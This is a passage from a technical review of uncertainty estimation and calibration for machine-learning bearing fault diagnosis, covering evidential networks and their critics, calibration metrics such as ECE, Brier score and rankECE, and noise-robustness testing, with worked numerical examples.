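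A loss averaged over the Dirichlet distribution is lowest when the total of its parameters is largest. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) explain that, for a convex loss, the average loss over a spread of predictions is at least as high as the loss at their average, so the network can always reduce it by narrowing the spread. The narrowest distribution represents complete certainty, and it minimises the loss regardless of the number of training examples. In the simulation by Jürgens and colleagues, the parameters were still growing after 15,000 passes through the data.

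This pressure is weak when there is a lot of evidence. For the ball-fault prediction with a total of 181, the log loss of the averaged prediction is 0.0528 and the averaged log loss is 0.0529. Hayta and colleagues prove that such differences shrink roughly in inverse proportion to the total. Both losses therefore mainly train the probabilities and do little to constrain the total.

### Penalties and the amount of data

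A penalty on all the evidence, including that for the true class, gives the total a definite value. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, worked out this value for a large family of methods. If $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty and $\eta_k$ the true probability of class $k$ for a given input, the best parameters are

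$$\alpha_k=1+\frac{\eta_k}{\lambda}.$$

Each label in the training data pulls the output towards a distribution with $1/\lambda$ units of evidence for that class and none for the others. When similar inputs have different labels, the best compromise divides the same $1/\lambda$ units in proportion to how often each label occurs. The total is therefore $K+1/\lambda$ for every familiar kind of input, whether the segment is clear or ambiguous, and more training data don't change it. Shen and colleagues trained such networks on image sets of increasing size and found that their epistemic uncertainty stayed almost constant while accuracy rose.

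Bengs and colleagues had argued that the uncertainty of penalised networks need not vanish with more data. Shen and colleagues found errors in two of the proofs. With those errors corrected, one of the two results no longer holds, but a stronger version of the other follows from the formula above.

The supporting simulation by Bengs and colleagues is also less clear than it looks. They estimated the bias of a coin and measured the remaining uncertainty by an entropy that ranges from 0 (complete certainty) to 9.97 (complete uncertainty). With a penalty weight of 10, the entropy fell from 9.96 after ten tosses to 4.87 after 100,000. Ordinary Bayesian uncertainty shrinks at the same rate, and the figures match a calculation that applies the penalty once for the whole dataset. Evidential networks apply it to every training example, so the total penalty grows with the data. Bengs and colleagues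 acknowledge this and note that one could reduce the weight as the dataset grows, but the engineer would then be setting the uncertainty by hand.

These results do not strictly cover the bearing network of Zhou, Chen and colleagues or the original method. Shen and colleagues treat the penalty as applying to the whole distribution, as do Jürgens and colleagues in their theorem on penalised losses, but the penalty that Sensoy and colleagues designed leaves out the true class.

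The last row of the table shows the effect of this penalty for two classes. It penalizes evidence for a fault in the segments labeled "healthy", which are most of them, and evidence for "healthy" in the few labeled "faulty". This leaves one best answer, 49.5 and 1, so the ambiguity of the first row disappears. But this answer depends on the overlap between the classes and on the weight of the penalty, and more data wouldn't change it. The penalty also distorts the fault probability, doubling it from 1% to 2%, though for missed faults this error is in the safe direction.

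If similar segments never have conflicting labels, this penalty doesn't limit the evidence for the true class. Tang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning*, see this as a basic flaw, because the network can keep lowering its loss by increasing that evidence. A network that fits every training segment perfectly can do the same, since each segment has only one label. The bearing network of Zhou, Chen and colleagues reached 100% accuracy on its training data, so its total of 181 probably depends in part on when training stopped. The critics' formulas don't apply to this network, but their conclusion that the total doesn't measure how much data the network learned from still holds.

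### Ranking unfamiliar inputs

The method can still be useful if unfamiliar inputs tend to get less evidence than familiar ones, because an alarm only requires inputs to be ranked in the right order. Jürgens and colleagues accept that this may explain why evidential networks detect unfamiliar inputs well. In an early example, Sensoy and colleagues gradually rotated an image of the digit 1. An ordinary network classified it as a 2 and then as a 5, with high confidence. The evidential network's uncertainty rose sharply after about 50 degrees of rotation.

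Machinery studies report similar behaviour. The bearing network's vacuity rises with added noise, and *Trustworthy fault diagnosis with uncertainty estimation* reports that an evidential network detected fault classes missing from its training data.

Shen and colleagues compare evidential networks to energy-based detectors, which train a classifier so that the sum of the exponentials of its scores is high for familiar inputs and low for unfamiliar ones. A softmax divides by this sum and then discards it. On this view, the Dirichlet distribution is a convenient way to compute a familiarity score, and its spread has no statistical meaning of its own. Shen and colleagues also varied the penalty weight from 0.0001 to 0.1 and found that smaller weights always improved the detection of unfamiliar images. By their formula, the smallest weight corresponds to 10,000 units of evidence for every familiar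 input, however few examples the network was trained on.

But the usual training doesn't ensure that unfamiliar inputs get less evidence than familiar ones, because the loss applies only to training inputs. Tang and colleagues trained networks on microscope images of blood cells and tested whether the networks could distinguish these from images of other tissues and organs. The original evidential method did worse than chance, with an average AUROC of 30%, so the unfamiliar images usually got more evidence than the familiar ones. Tang and colleagues suggest that the medical images produced unusually strong features inside the network, which the last layer converted into evidence regardless of what they represented. Unusually strong vibration might have the same effect. Dividing each segment by its standard deviation removes differences in overall amplitude, but the features inside the network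 could still be unusually strong.

### Repairs and how they performed

Several methods try to make the evidence fall for unfamiliar inputs:

- Fisher-information weighting estimates how informative the evidence for each class is and adjusts the loss accordingly. *A test-time adaptation method using evidential deep learning* uses it in a network for machine diagnosis.
- Density models estimate how common a segment's features are among the training examples of each class. The evidence for a class is the number of its training examples multiplied by this density, so it falls towards zero far from the training data. *Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) is a recent proposal of this type.
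- Re-EDL, from *Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning* (2024), simplifies the loss and replaces the "plus one" in each Dirichlet parameter with a number that the engineer can adjust.
- VI-EDL, the method of Tang and colleagues, applies the penalty to all classes and limits the evidence. The evidence for a class depends on the angle between the input's features and a learned prototype for that class, so stronger features alone don't increase it.

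Density models need particular care with vibration data. They count training examples, so overlapping segments from one bearing would inflate the evidence.

Tang and colleagues compared these methods on two tasks. One set of networks learned ten classes of everyday objects and animals, then had to detect photographs of other things, such as house numbers and flowers. The other set learned the blood cells. The table gives the AUROC for telling unfamiliar images from familiar ones, averaged over each task's three unfamiliar image sets. For Re-EDL and VI-EDL on photographs, the averages are recalculated from the paper's figures for the three sets, because its printed averages of 89.6% and 91.3% don't match those figures.

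| Method | Photographs | Medical images |
|---|---|---|
| Single softmax network | 79.2% | 43.7% |
| Ensemble of five | 85.2% | 51.7% |
| Original evidential method | 81.7% | 29.9% |
| Fisher-information weighting | 84.8% | 50.8% |
| Density model (NatPN) | 85.4% | 64.8% |
| Re-EDL | 88.3% | 56.6% |
| VI-EDL | 89.7% | 75.2% |

On the photographs, every repair needed only a single pass to come close to the ensemble or beat it. On the medical images, the ensemble was barely better than chance, and only the density model and VI-EDL were clearly better. The networks' accuracy on familiar photographs ranged from 82% to 92%, so some of these differences may come from better learned features rather than the uncertainty methods. The comparison did not include vibration signals.

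Shen and colleagues found less benefit from the repairs in their own tests, which also used photographs. Fisher-information weighting made no significant difference. Density models had no clear advantage over simpler evidential methods, and they could fail even when the number of features was moderate. The two studies used different data and training procedures, so an engineer can't assume that a repair will work on a new task.

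The repair that Shen and colleagues favour is distillation, in which one network learns to imitate the predictions of several others. They argue that uncertainty from limited data has meaning only in relation to the different networks that the data could have produced. Their version has three steps:

1. Train several ordinary networks, each on a different random part of the training data.
2. Record the class probabilities that each network gives for every training example.
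3. Train one evidential network so that its Dirichlet distribution for each example fits the recorded probabilities.

The device beside the machine then needs only the last network and a single pass. In tests on two image sets, distilled networks were better than the other evidential methods at detecting both unfamiliar images and their own errors, particularly on the set with 100 classes. Their uncertainty also fell as the training data grew. The drawback is that all the networks in the first step must still be trained.

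For machinery, the random parts in the first step should leave out whole bearings. If every network trains on segments from the same bearings, their disagreement won't show how much the answer depends on which bearings were available. Distillation also can't be expected to correct a mistake that all the original networks share. The distilled network learns how much the original networks disagree from the training examples alone, so its uncertainty for an unfamiliar signal is an extrapolation.

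Some researchers accept the criticism and keep the simpler method. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which estimates how relevant search results are from users' clicks, acknowledges that, in theory, its loss doesn't lead to the right distribution. It stops training early, adds a term that rewards spread-out distributions, and treats the result as a useful stand-in for uncertainty.

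An engineer who uses vacuity this way has to choose the alarm threshold separately for each trained network. By Shen and colleagues' formula, reducing the penalty weight from 0.01 to 0.001 in a ten-class network lowers the vacuity of every familiar segment from 9% to 1%, without changing which class is most probable. A threshold of 5% would therefore flag all of these segments at the higher weight and none at the lower.

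## Measuring whether the confidence is calibrated

Bayesian networks, ensembles and evidential networks all produce class probabilities, which an engineer can check against the true condition of test machines. This check is necessary because the softmax output of a diagnosis network often differs from the network's true chance of being right, as Shao, Xiao and colleagues (2025) point out in *面向可信机械故障诊断的模型校准方法*. The test bearings must not appear in the training data, since such leakage makes the confidence look more reliable than it is.

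### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence. To draw one:

1. Sort the test segments into bins by confidence, for example one bin for 80% to 90% and another for 90% to 100%.
2. Calculate the mean confidence and the accuracy in each bin.
3. Plot one point per bin, with mean confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis.

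Points on the diagonal indicate calibration, and points below it indicate overconfidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) summarises the diagram as the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of segments $n_b$ in each bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\mathrm{acc}_b-\mathrm{conf}_b\right|$$

Suppose a test has 1,000 segments, each from a different machine. The model gives 900 of them 99% confidence and gets 891 right, and it gives the other 100 a confidence of 90% and gets 60 right. The first group has no gap and the second has a gap of 30 percentage points, so

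$$\mathrm{ECE}=0.9\times0+0.1\times0.30=0.03.$$

In the second group, the model is wrong on 40% of diagnoses, four times the 10% its confidence implies, even though the average error is only 3 points. If those 100 diagnoses are all "healthy", the model has missed faults in 40 machines. An operator who inspects at a fault probability of 20% would leave all 40 running.

The maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, would be 0.30 here. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, suggests that this metric may suit safety-critical uses best, but warns that it is sensitive to where the bins are placed when the test set is small.

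A low ECE doesn't show that the confidence is useful. As *JUCAL* (2026) points out, replacing every confidence with the model's overall accuracy reduces the ECE to zero. A very high ECE still shows that something is wrong.

### Brier score and log loss

The Brier score and log loss don't need bins. If $c_i$ is the confidence in diagnosis $i$, and $z_i$ is 1 if the diagnosis is right and 0 if it is wrong, they are

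$$\mathrm{Brier}=\frac1N\sum_i(c_i-z_i)^2,\qquad \text{log loss}=-\frac1N\sum_i\left[z_i\ln c_i+(1-z_i)\ln(1-c_i)\right].$$

The same formulas can score a predicted fault probability if $c_i$ is that probability and $z_i$ is 1 for a faulty machine. With several classes, the Brier score adds up the squared errors for all of them, and log loss uses the predicted probability of the true class. Some authors also divide the Brier score by the number of classes, so published values aren't always comparable.

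Both scores are lowest, on average, when the model gives the true probabilities. In the example, the Brier score is 0.042 and the log loss is 0.149. Reducing the second group's confidence from 90% to the correct 60% lowers them to 0.033 and 0.118.

Neither score measures calibration alone. The Brier score has three parts, which Lane calls reliability, resolution and uncertainty. Here they are

$$0.0419=0.0090-0.0137+0.0466.$$

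The first part of the Brier score is the calibration error, the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy. The second lowers the score for separating a group with 99% accuracy from one with 60%. The third, which is the largest, depends only on the overall accuracy of 95.1%. When the Brier score measures a fault probability, the third part depends on how common faults are, so the score can look excellent if faults are rare. If one machine in 1,000 is faulty, a model that gives every machine a fault probability of 0.1% has a Brier score of 0.001, even though it doesn't distinguish faulty machines from healthy ones.

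Log loss penalises confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. If a classifier gives a faulty machine a fault probability of 0.1%, the log loss is 6.9, and at 0.0001% it is 13.8, whereas the Brier score is about 1 in both cases. This sensitivity makes log loss useful for finding missed faults, but one wrongly labelled recording can dominate the average, and a probability of exactly zero for the true class makes the loss infinite.

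The scores also don't account for what each error costs the operator. The costly mistake in the inspection example, giving a fault probability of 0.5% instead of 4%, adds only 0.0012 to the Brier score. The harmless mistake of giving 60% instead of 90% adds 0.09. Log loss reduces the imbalance but still penalizes the harmless mistake more, by 0.23 compared with 0.05 for the costly one.

### When nearly every answer is right

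Benchmarks with almost perfect accuracy are poor tests of calibration. On a test without errors, such as three of the four Case Western loads in the study by Leyva-Vazquez and colleagues, the accuracy in every bin is 100%, so the ECE is 1 minus the average confidence. The most confident model therefore gets the best score, even if it would be just as confident about its mistakes on another machine.

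Higher accuracy can lower the ECE even if the confidence stays the same. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, show this for a model that gives every answer the same confidence $q$. If its accuracy $a$ is no higher than $q$, then

$$\mathrm{ECE}=q-a.$$

Expected calibration error (ECE) depends on a model's accuracy as well as its confidence. A model that is always 99.9% confident has an ECE of 0.005 if 99.4% of its answers are right and 0.049 if 95% are. Yang and colleagues compared pairs of language models and found that the more accurate one model was relative to the other, the lower its relative ECE tended to be (correlation −0.67). When they compared each pair only on questions that both models had answered correctly or both had answered wrongly, the model with the better overall ECE often had the worse ECE.

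ECE is still useful to an operator, because if two models give the same confidence, the confidence of the one that is right more often is more reliable. But when a study credits a Bayesian or evidential method with better calibration, the method may only have raised accuracy. Comparing the two networks on segments that both got right or both got wrong would help to separate changes in confidence from changes in accuracy.

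### How the bins change the result

Wide bins can hide errors that cancel. Suppose a classifier labels 50 segments with 92% confidence and gets all of them right, then labels another 50 with 98% confidence and gets 45 right. A single bin from 90% to 100% has a mean confidence of 95% and an accuracy of 95%, so the ECE is zero. Splitting the bin at 95% gives a gap of 8 points in each new bin and an ECE of 0.08.

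Narrow bins have the opposite problem, because they contain so few segments that accuracy can differ noticeably from confidence by chance. Even for a perfectly calibrated model, the gap at 90% confidence averages 7 points in a bin of ten segments, compared with 0.8 points in a bin of 1,000. ECE ignores the direction of each gap, so these chance gaps don't cancel out.

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated a perfectly calibrated image classifier. With 200 test images and the usual 15 equal-width bins, the expected calibration error (ECE) was consistently large. Bins with equal numbers of images gave more accurate estimates. They also proposed using as many of these equal-count bins as possible while accuracy still rises from each bin to the next. They then used the standard ECE and their own version to choose a recalibration method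 for each of ten image classifiers. The standard ECE led to the same choice as a more elaborate reference calculation for three classifiers, and their version did so for seven.

An engineer can estimate how much of an ECE is due to chance. They keep the model's confidences but replace the real outcomes with random ones, drawn so that a diagnosis with 90% confidence has a 90% chance of being right, and then recalculate the ECE. Repeating this 1,000 times gives the range of ECEs a calibrated model would get on a test of this size. Lane describes a more general version called consistency resampling.

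Chatterjee and Barber (2026) explain in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* that no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of the true calibration error for every possible model, whatever the sample size. A finite test rarely contains two machines with the same stated probability, so the true frequencies could vary widely between neighbouring probabilities without anyone noticing, though in practice they usually change smoothly.

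Chatterjee and Barber's alternative, rankECE, needs no bins. It sorts $n$ cases by stated probability $Z_i$ and multiplies the errors of neighbours:

$$\mathrm{rankECE}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}(Y_i-Z_i)(Y_{i+1}-Z_{i+1}),$$

where $Y_i$ is 1 for a faulty machine and 0 for a healthy one. In a calibrated model the errors average zero and are independent, so the products also average zero. If the model understates the risk of both neighbours by 3 points, the product averages $0.03^2$. On average, rankECE never exceeds the true squared calibration error.

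This reasoning requires independent cases. Two segments from one bearing share a label and often get similar probabilities, so they may be ranked next to each other and have errors in the same direction, which would make RankECE too high. Using one segment per bearing avoids this but leaves very few cases.

### Checking the fault probability itself

The fault probability, which is 1 minus the probability of "healthy", is calibrated if it matches the share of machines given that probability that are faulty. *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that, for a yes-or-no outcome, the predicted probability should be compared with the share of positive cases, not with accuracy. If a calibrated model gives 100 machines a 1% fault probability, it will call them all healthy and should be correct for about 99 of them, so its accuracy will be about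 99% even though the fault probability is 1%.

The bins should be narrow near the inspection threshold. With ten equal bins, the lowest one covers every fault probability from 0 to 10%, so it combines machines on both sides of a 1% threshold. An invented test of 10,000 machines shows what smaller groups can reveal:

| Stated fault probability | Machines | Expected faults | Actual faults | Actual share |
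|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7,000 | 7 | 7 | 0.1% |
| 0.5% | 2,000 | 10 | 80 | 4% |
| 2% | 600 | 12 | 12 | 2% |
| 30% | 400 | 120 | 120 | 30% |

The fault probability has an ECE of only 0.007. But an operator who inspects machines with a fault probability above 1% would leave 9,000 running, expecting about 17 of them to be faulty when 87 are. Lane similarly warns that stating a probability of 0.001 when the true one is 0.01 is a tenfold error but adds almost nothing to ECE. *Cautious Calibration in Binary Classification* (2024) limits its analysis to probabilities above 90%, because decisions depend on that range when one kind of error is much worse than the other.

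If the proportion of faults in the test set differs from that in the plant, measuring calibration for the plant requires first correcting the model's probabilities for the plant's base rate, then weighting the test cases to match that rate. If 60% of machines in the test set are faulty but 0.1% in the plant are, each faulty case gets a weight of $0.001/0.6\approx0.0017$ and each healthy case a weight of $0.999/0.4\approx2.5$.

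Checking each fault separately can show which one causes an error. *Fault detection and diagnosis for the engine electrical system* (2025), a study of a space launcher, treats each class as a yes-or-no problem and calibrates each one separately. Averaging the ECE over the classes gives the class-wise ECE. However, small errors in the separate classes can add up. If the model gives each of three faults a probability of 0.3% and the true probability of each is 1.3%, every class is off by only 1 percentage point. But the model's total fault probability is 0.9%, just below the inspection threshold, while the true total is 3.9%.

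### How many faults a test needs

A model that finds every fault in a test may still miss some in service. If it misses a share $m$ of faults, the chance of no misses in $n$ independent faults is $(1-m)^n$. For $m=1\%$ and $n=300$, this is 4.9%, so a perfect result on 300 faults only shows, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below about 1%. In general, a test with no misses shows that the rate is below about $3/n$, so showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 faults. If the model misses one fault in the test, showing a rate below 1% takes about 470 faults.

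*A Trustworthy Industrial Fault Diagnosis Architecture* (2025) reports ECE, log loss and the Brier score for machinery with six fault types. Its dataset has 2,100 samples, 210 of them for testing. If the classes are equal in size, the test set has 30 samples of each condition. Even if all 30 samples of one fault were independent and the model detected every one, its true miss rate for that fault could be almost 10%.

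Repeated recordings of one bearing add little to this count. If misses on them have a correlation of $\rho$, $n$ recordings are equivalent to about $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$ independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, the 80 Paderborn recordings of each bearing are equivalent to about two. Leyva-Vazquez and colleagues tested at an unseen speed on 5,859 overlapping segments from only four recordings, one for each condition, and they present their statistics as describing only that test.

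The miss rate is different from the risk of a fault after a "healthy" diagnosis. If a model misses 1% of faults and one machine in 100 is faulty, only about one "healthy" diagnosis in 10,000 is wrong. Confirming that figure directly would require checking about 30,000 machines diagnosed as "healthy", so testing on known faults is much more efficient. But the figure is an average, and the risk is higher for machines whose stated fault probability is close to the threshold.

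Measuring calibration also requires checking that the machines classified as healthy are in fact healthy. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends checking how thoroughly and for how long a study looked for harm before accepting that it found none. A plant that never opens the machines its model classifies as healthy will record few missed faults until those machines fail.

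### Whether the doubtful answers are the wrong ones

An operator who can review only some diagnoses needs confidence scores that rank correct diagnoses above wrong ones, which the AUROC for errors measures. In the example with 1,000 segments, if we pair a random correct diagnosis with a random wrong one, the correct one has the higher confidence in 76% of pairs and the two tie in 22%. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of 0.88. Changing the second group's confidence from 90% to 60% corrects its calibration but leaves the AUROC at 0.88, because the order stays the same.

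A risk-coverage curve shows how much an operator can reduce errors by reviewing doubtful cases. Coverage is the share of cases that the model classifies without review, chosen in order from most to least confident, and risk is the error rate among them. In the example, the risk is 4.9% at full coverage and 1% at 90% coverage. To study missed faults, the engineer can instead count the faulty machines among those the model classifies as healthy.

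The area under this curve, or AURC, is the average risk over all levels of coverage. It depends on accuracy as well as ranking, because randomly ordered confidence values would give an AURC equal to the overall error rate. Leyva-Vazquez and colleagues' results at the unseen speed show why this matters. They tested logistic regression both alone and in an ensemble with two other classifiers.

| Classifier | Score used for ranking | Overall error rate | AURC |
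|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | Predictive entropy | 59% | 0.39 |
| Ensemble | Confidence | 59% | 0.41 |
| Ensemble | Share of classifiers that disagree with the diagnosis | 59% | 0.45 |
| Logistic regression | Confidence | 42% | 0.38 |

Logistic regression had the lowest AURC, but mainly because it made fewer errors. Its ranking lowered AURC by only 0.04 compared with random order, whereas ranking by entropy lowered the ensemble's by 0.20. Even so, the ensemble's error rate didn't rise steadily with entropy. It was 16% in the lowest entropy decile, 85% in the fifth, and between 71% and 78% in the top five. Entropy therefore identified a relatively safe group of segments, but not the ones most likely to be misclassified.

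### Epistemic calibration

None of these measures tests whether the disagreement within an ensemble is itself accurate. Hoarau (2026), in *Can We Trust Our Models?*, proposes such a test for problems with two classes. A Bayesian network or ensemble gives each segment $X$ a distribution $\Pi(X)$ of fault probabilities, one from each member. The model is epistemically calibrated if, for every such distribution $\Psi$, the share of faulty machines among the segments that receive it equals its mean:

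$$\Pr\left(Y=1\mid\Pi(X)=\Psi\right)=\mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\Psi}[\phi].$$

An ordinary calibration test pools all segments with the same mean predicted fault probability. Suppose all five ensemble members predict 2% for one group of segments. For another group of equal size, four members predict 0.1% and the fifth predicts 9.6%, which also averages 2%. If 0.5% of the first group and 3.5% of the second are faulty, the combined fault rate is 2%, so the model passes the ordinary test. It fails the epistemic test because neither group has a fault rate of 2%.

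Hoarau proves that the definition is equivalent to a condition on the variance. If $r$ is the true share of faulty machines for a given distribution and $\bar\phi$ is its mean, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(r-\phi)^2\right]=(r-\bar\phi)^2+\mathrm{Var}(\phi).$$

The members' average squared distance from the truth therefore equals their variance only if $r=\bar\phi$. The expected epistemic calibration error (EECE) estimates how far a model is from this equality. It groups test cases for which all the members make similar predictions, then compares the two quantities in each group:

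$$\mathrm{EECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}\left|\frac1H\sum_{h=1}^{H}(\mathrm{freq}_b-\mathrm{conf}_{h,b})^2-\mathrm{var}_b\right|.$$

Here $H$ is the number of members, $\mathrm{freq}_b$ is the share of faulty cases in group $b$, $\mathrm{conf}_{h,b}$ is the average prediction of member $h$, and $\mathrm{var}_b$ is the average variance between members. Dividing each of five members' predictions into ten intervals would create 100,000 groups, most of them empty, so Hoarau forms the groups with a clustering algorithm. In a simulation with 10,000 test cases, about 200 clusters gave a good estimate. No public bearing dataset has anywhere near 10,000 independent bearings.

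In the simulations, a random forest's EECE fell from 0.07 with ten training examples to 0.007 with more than 50. Hoarau then tested several methods on small photographs, asking each model whether an image belonged to a particular class. Monte Carlo dropout and DropConnect, which switches off individual weights instead of units, did well. The random forest did worst of the methods the theory covers, with an EECE of about 0.04. Deep ensembles scored about 0.01, hardly different from dropout at the published precision.

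These EECE values are in squared units, so they look smaller than the errors they represent. With small groups, the variance terms nearly cancel, leaving the squared gap between the average prediction and the observed frequency. An EECE of 0.01 then corresponds to a typical gap of 10 percentage points. Predicting a fault probability of 0.5% when the correct value is 4% adds only 0.0012, which rounds to zero in a table with two decimal places.

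Hoarau proves that, in an epistemically calibrated model, the spread between members gives no information about the outcome beyond their mean fault probability. If the fault rate always equals that mean, two segments with a mean of 2% have the same risk whether or not the members agree. A separate uncertainty alarm based on disagreement would then send some machines for inspection and leave others running at the same risk. The operator would do better to use the mean alone.

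Real models may not satisfy this condition, and an engineer can check by comparing cases with similar average probabilities but different amounts of disagreement. In the lowest-entropy half of the segments studied by Leyva-Vazquez and colleagues, the error rate was 28% when all three classifiers agreed and 64% otherwise. But the two groups also differed in their average probabilities. After a linear adjustment for the two highest probabilities and the entropy, the correlation between disagreement and error was only 0.02, so the average may already have contained most of the information that disagreement seemed to add.

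Disagreement between models was more useful when their inputs differed. In another experiment by the same researchers, one logistic regression used features of the signal over time and a second used its frequencies. The difference between their predictions ranked the first model's errors better than that model's own entropy did, with an AURC of 0.29 against 0.36. It still correlated with the errors, at 0.31, after adjusting for the first model's two highest probabilities. But that adjustment didn't include the second model's probabilities, so averaging the two models might capture some of the same benefit.

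Hoarau's theorem applies only to the population in which the model is calibrated. A broken cage or a failed sensor may produce signals that were absent from the test data, and the theorem then guarantees nothing about the average fault probability. Disagreement could still help detect such signals, so an engineer should test an uncertainty alarm on unfamiliar inputs before discarding it.

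## Testing confidence under noise and changed operating conditions

A machine in service rarely runs exactly as it did when the training data were recorded. Someone installs a pump next to it, a sensor cable wears, or the operator slows the line. Calibration measured under the old conditions may then no longer hold. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, showed this for classifiers of images, text and online advertisements. They distorted the images in 16 ways at five strengths each. With every method they tested, calibration worsened as the distortion grew, and good calibration on familiar data usually didn't carry over to distorted data. Deep ensembles performed best on most tasks, and an ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit. None of the data came from machinery, so an engineer has to repeat the test on vibration signals.

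### How to run the test

The engineer keeps the trained network fixed and makes the test segments gradually harder. The usual way is to add random noise at a chosen signal-to-noise ratio (SNR):

$$\mathrm{SNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{P_{\text{signal}}}{P_{\text{noise}}}$$

At a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 4 dB, the signal has 2.5 times the power of the noise. The two have equal power at 0 dB, and at −4 dB the noise has 2.5 times the power of the signal. To reach a given SNR, the software adds Gaussian noise to each reading, with a standard deviation $10^{-\mathrm{SNR}/20}$ times that of the signal, or 1.58 times at −4 dB.

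1. Train on clean recordings, set all thresholds on the calibration bearings, and change nothing afterwards.

2. Add noise to the segments of every class in the test set, including the healthy ones, at several levels such as 10, 4, 0, −4 and −10 dB. Repeat each level with new random numbers.

3. Add the noise before scaling the segments, since noise in a plant also arrives before scaling. Dividing a noisy segment by its standard deviation shrinks the original vibration to 71% of its usual size at 0 dB and 53% at −4 dB.

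4. Test changes of speed and load separately, one at a time if the data allow it. In the Paderborn settings that *LSR-Net* (2026) lists, one pair differs only in speed (1,500 or 900 revolutions per minute) and another only in the radial force on the bearing (1,000 or 400 newtons).

5. At each level, calculate the accuracy over all segments, the share of faulty segments classified as healthy, the share of healthy segments classified as faulty, and the calibration of the fault probability. Plot each of them against the severity of the change.

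The plots show whether confidence falls as much as accuracy. If accuracy drops from 99% to 70% and average confidence drops from 98% to 71%, the operator has more doubtful cases, but the confidence values are still about right on average. If average confidence stays at 95%, it overstates accuracy by 25 percentage points.

Testing every segment at the same SNR adds more noise to those with stronger vibration. A badly damaged bearing may vibrate with four times the power of a healthy one, so at 0 dB the noise added to its segments has twice the amplitude. Noise from a neighbouring machine doesn't depend on the bearing's condition, so the test is worth repeating with the same absolute noise level in every class. SNR is also calculated from the total vibration, so it doesn't measure how visible the fault is. If the impacts from a small pit carry 1% of the vibration's power, noise at 0 dB has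 100 times the power of those impacts.

### What added noise leaves out

The random numbers are independent from one reading to the next, which spreads the noise evenly over all frequencies. A neighbouring gearbox produces tones and repeated impacts that can resemble a fault, and its noise continues from one segment to the next. Averaging the diagnoses of many segments reduces errors from random noise but may not reduce those from the gearbox's steady hum.

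Added noise can't imitate a change of speed either. *Physics-Informed Graph Learning with Uncertainty Awareness for Open-Set Domain Generalization* (2026) identifies the drift of fault frequencies under changing conditions as a cause of unreliable features. Slowing the shaft from 1,500 to 900 revolutions per minute lowers every fault frequency by 40% but doesn't change the frequency at which the housing rings. Each segment also contains fewer impacts, because the slower shaft completes only a quarter of a turn during a Paderborn segment of 1,024 readings. An outer-race fault that produces 3.6 impacts per turn, as on the Case Western rig, would then average less than one impact per segment, and some segments would contain no trace of it.

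Load and damage can also affect each other. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fault Diagnosis of Dynamic Systems Under Unknown Operating Conditions* that a fault can change how a machine vibrates and transmits force, so that its actual operating condition drifts from the one the operator set. The features a network learns then mix signs of load with signs of damage, so training the network to ignore load may also remove information about the fault.

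Noise tests remain useful for showing which errors appear first. *A Time-Frequency Dual-Domain Multi-Scale Convolutional Neural Network for Bearing Fault Diagnosis* (2026) reports 89 errors in 1,187 segments (7.5%) at −4 dB. The network recognised every healthy segment, and 41 of the errors were outer-race faults labelled as ball faults. The relevant frequencies of these two faults, about 106 and 70 hertz, are too close to separate in 21-millisecond segments, which can only distinguish frequencies at least about 47 hertz apart. Mistaking one fault for another still leads to an inspection, so this error rate can be less worrying than a lower one made up of missed faults.

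### The evidential VGG network

Zhou, Chen and colleagues trained their evidential network on clean Case Western data, then added Gaussian noise to the test segments of each of the ten classes in turn, leaving the other nine clean. They used noise levels of 4, 0 and −4 dB, which they call slight, medium and strong. They also simulated a failing sensor with salt-and-pepper noise, which sets randomly chosen readings to the highest or lowest value in the range. Because the test segments overlapped heavily with the training segments, the disturbance was almost the only difference between them.

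The next table gives their averages over the ten classes. The column for recognised segments is recalculated from the published accuracy.

| Disturbance | Reported accuracy | Disturbed segments recognised | Mean vacuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight Gaussian noise | 98.1% | about 81% | 35% |
| Medium Gaussian noise | 95.3% | about 53% | 52% |
| Strong Gaussian noise | 92.3% | about 23% | 66% |
| Slight sensor failure | 97.4% | about 74% | 35% |
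| Medium sensor failure | 95.4% | about 54% | 50% |
| Strong sensor failure | 93.3% | about 33% | 64% |

The two accuracy columns differ so much because the reported accuracy is the share of all 3,000 test segments that the network correctly places inside or outside the disturbed class. Of these, 2,700 are clean segments from other classes, and nearly all are easy to place. A network that recognised none of the 300 disturbed segments would still score about 90%. Under strong Gaussian noise, the reported 92.3% means about 232 errors, almost all of which must be on disturbed segments.

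The same definition explains why Zhou, Chen and colleagues report the accuracy on clean data as both 99.37% and 99.90%. If 19 of 3,000 segments are misclassified, 99.37% are classified correctly. But each error lowers the yes-or-no score of only two classes, the true one and the one assigned, so the average over ten classes is about 99.9%. Their comparison with other published networks therefore makes the evidential network look better than it is. Only a tenth of the test segments in that comparison contained noise, and most of the correct answers counted in the network's 92.3% score came from clean segments.

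### Missed faults behind 95% accuracy

Zhou, Chen and colleagues publish full results for one of the ball faults, 0.014 inches across, at the medium level of each disturbance. These include recall (the share of a class's segments that the network recognises) and precision (the share of segments assigned to a class that belong to it). With Gaussian noise, accuracy for this class was 95.13% but recall was only 51.33%, so the network misread 146 of its 300 segments.

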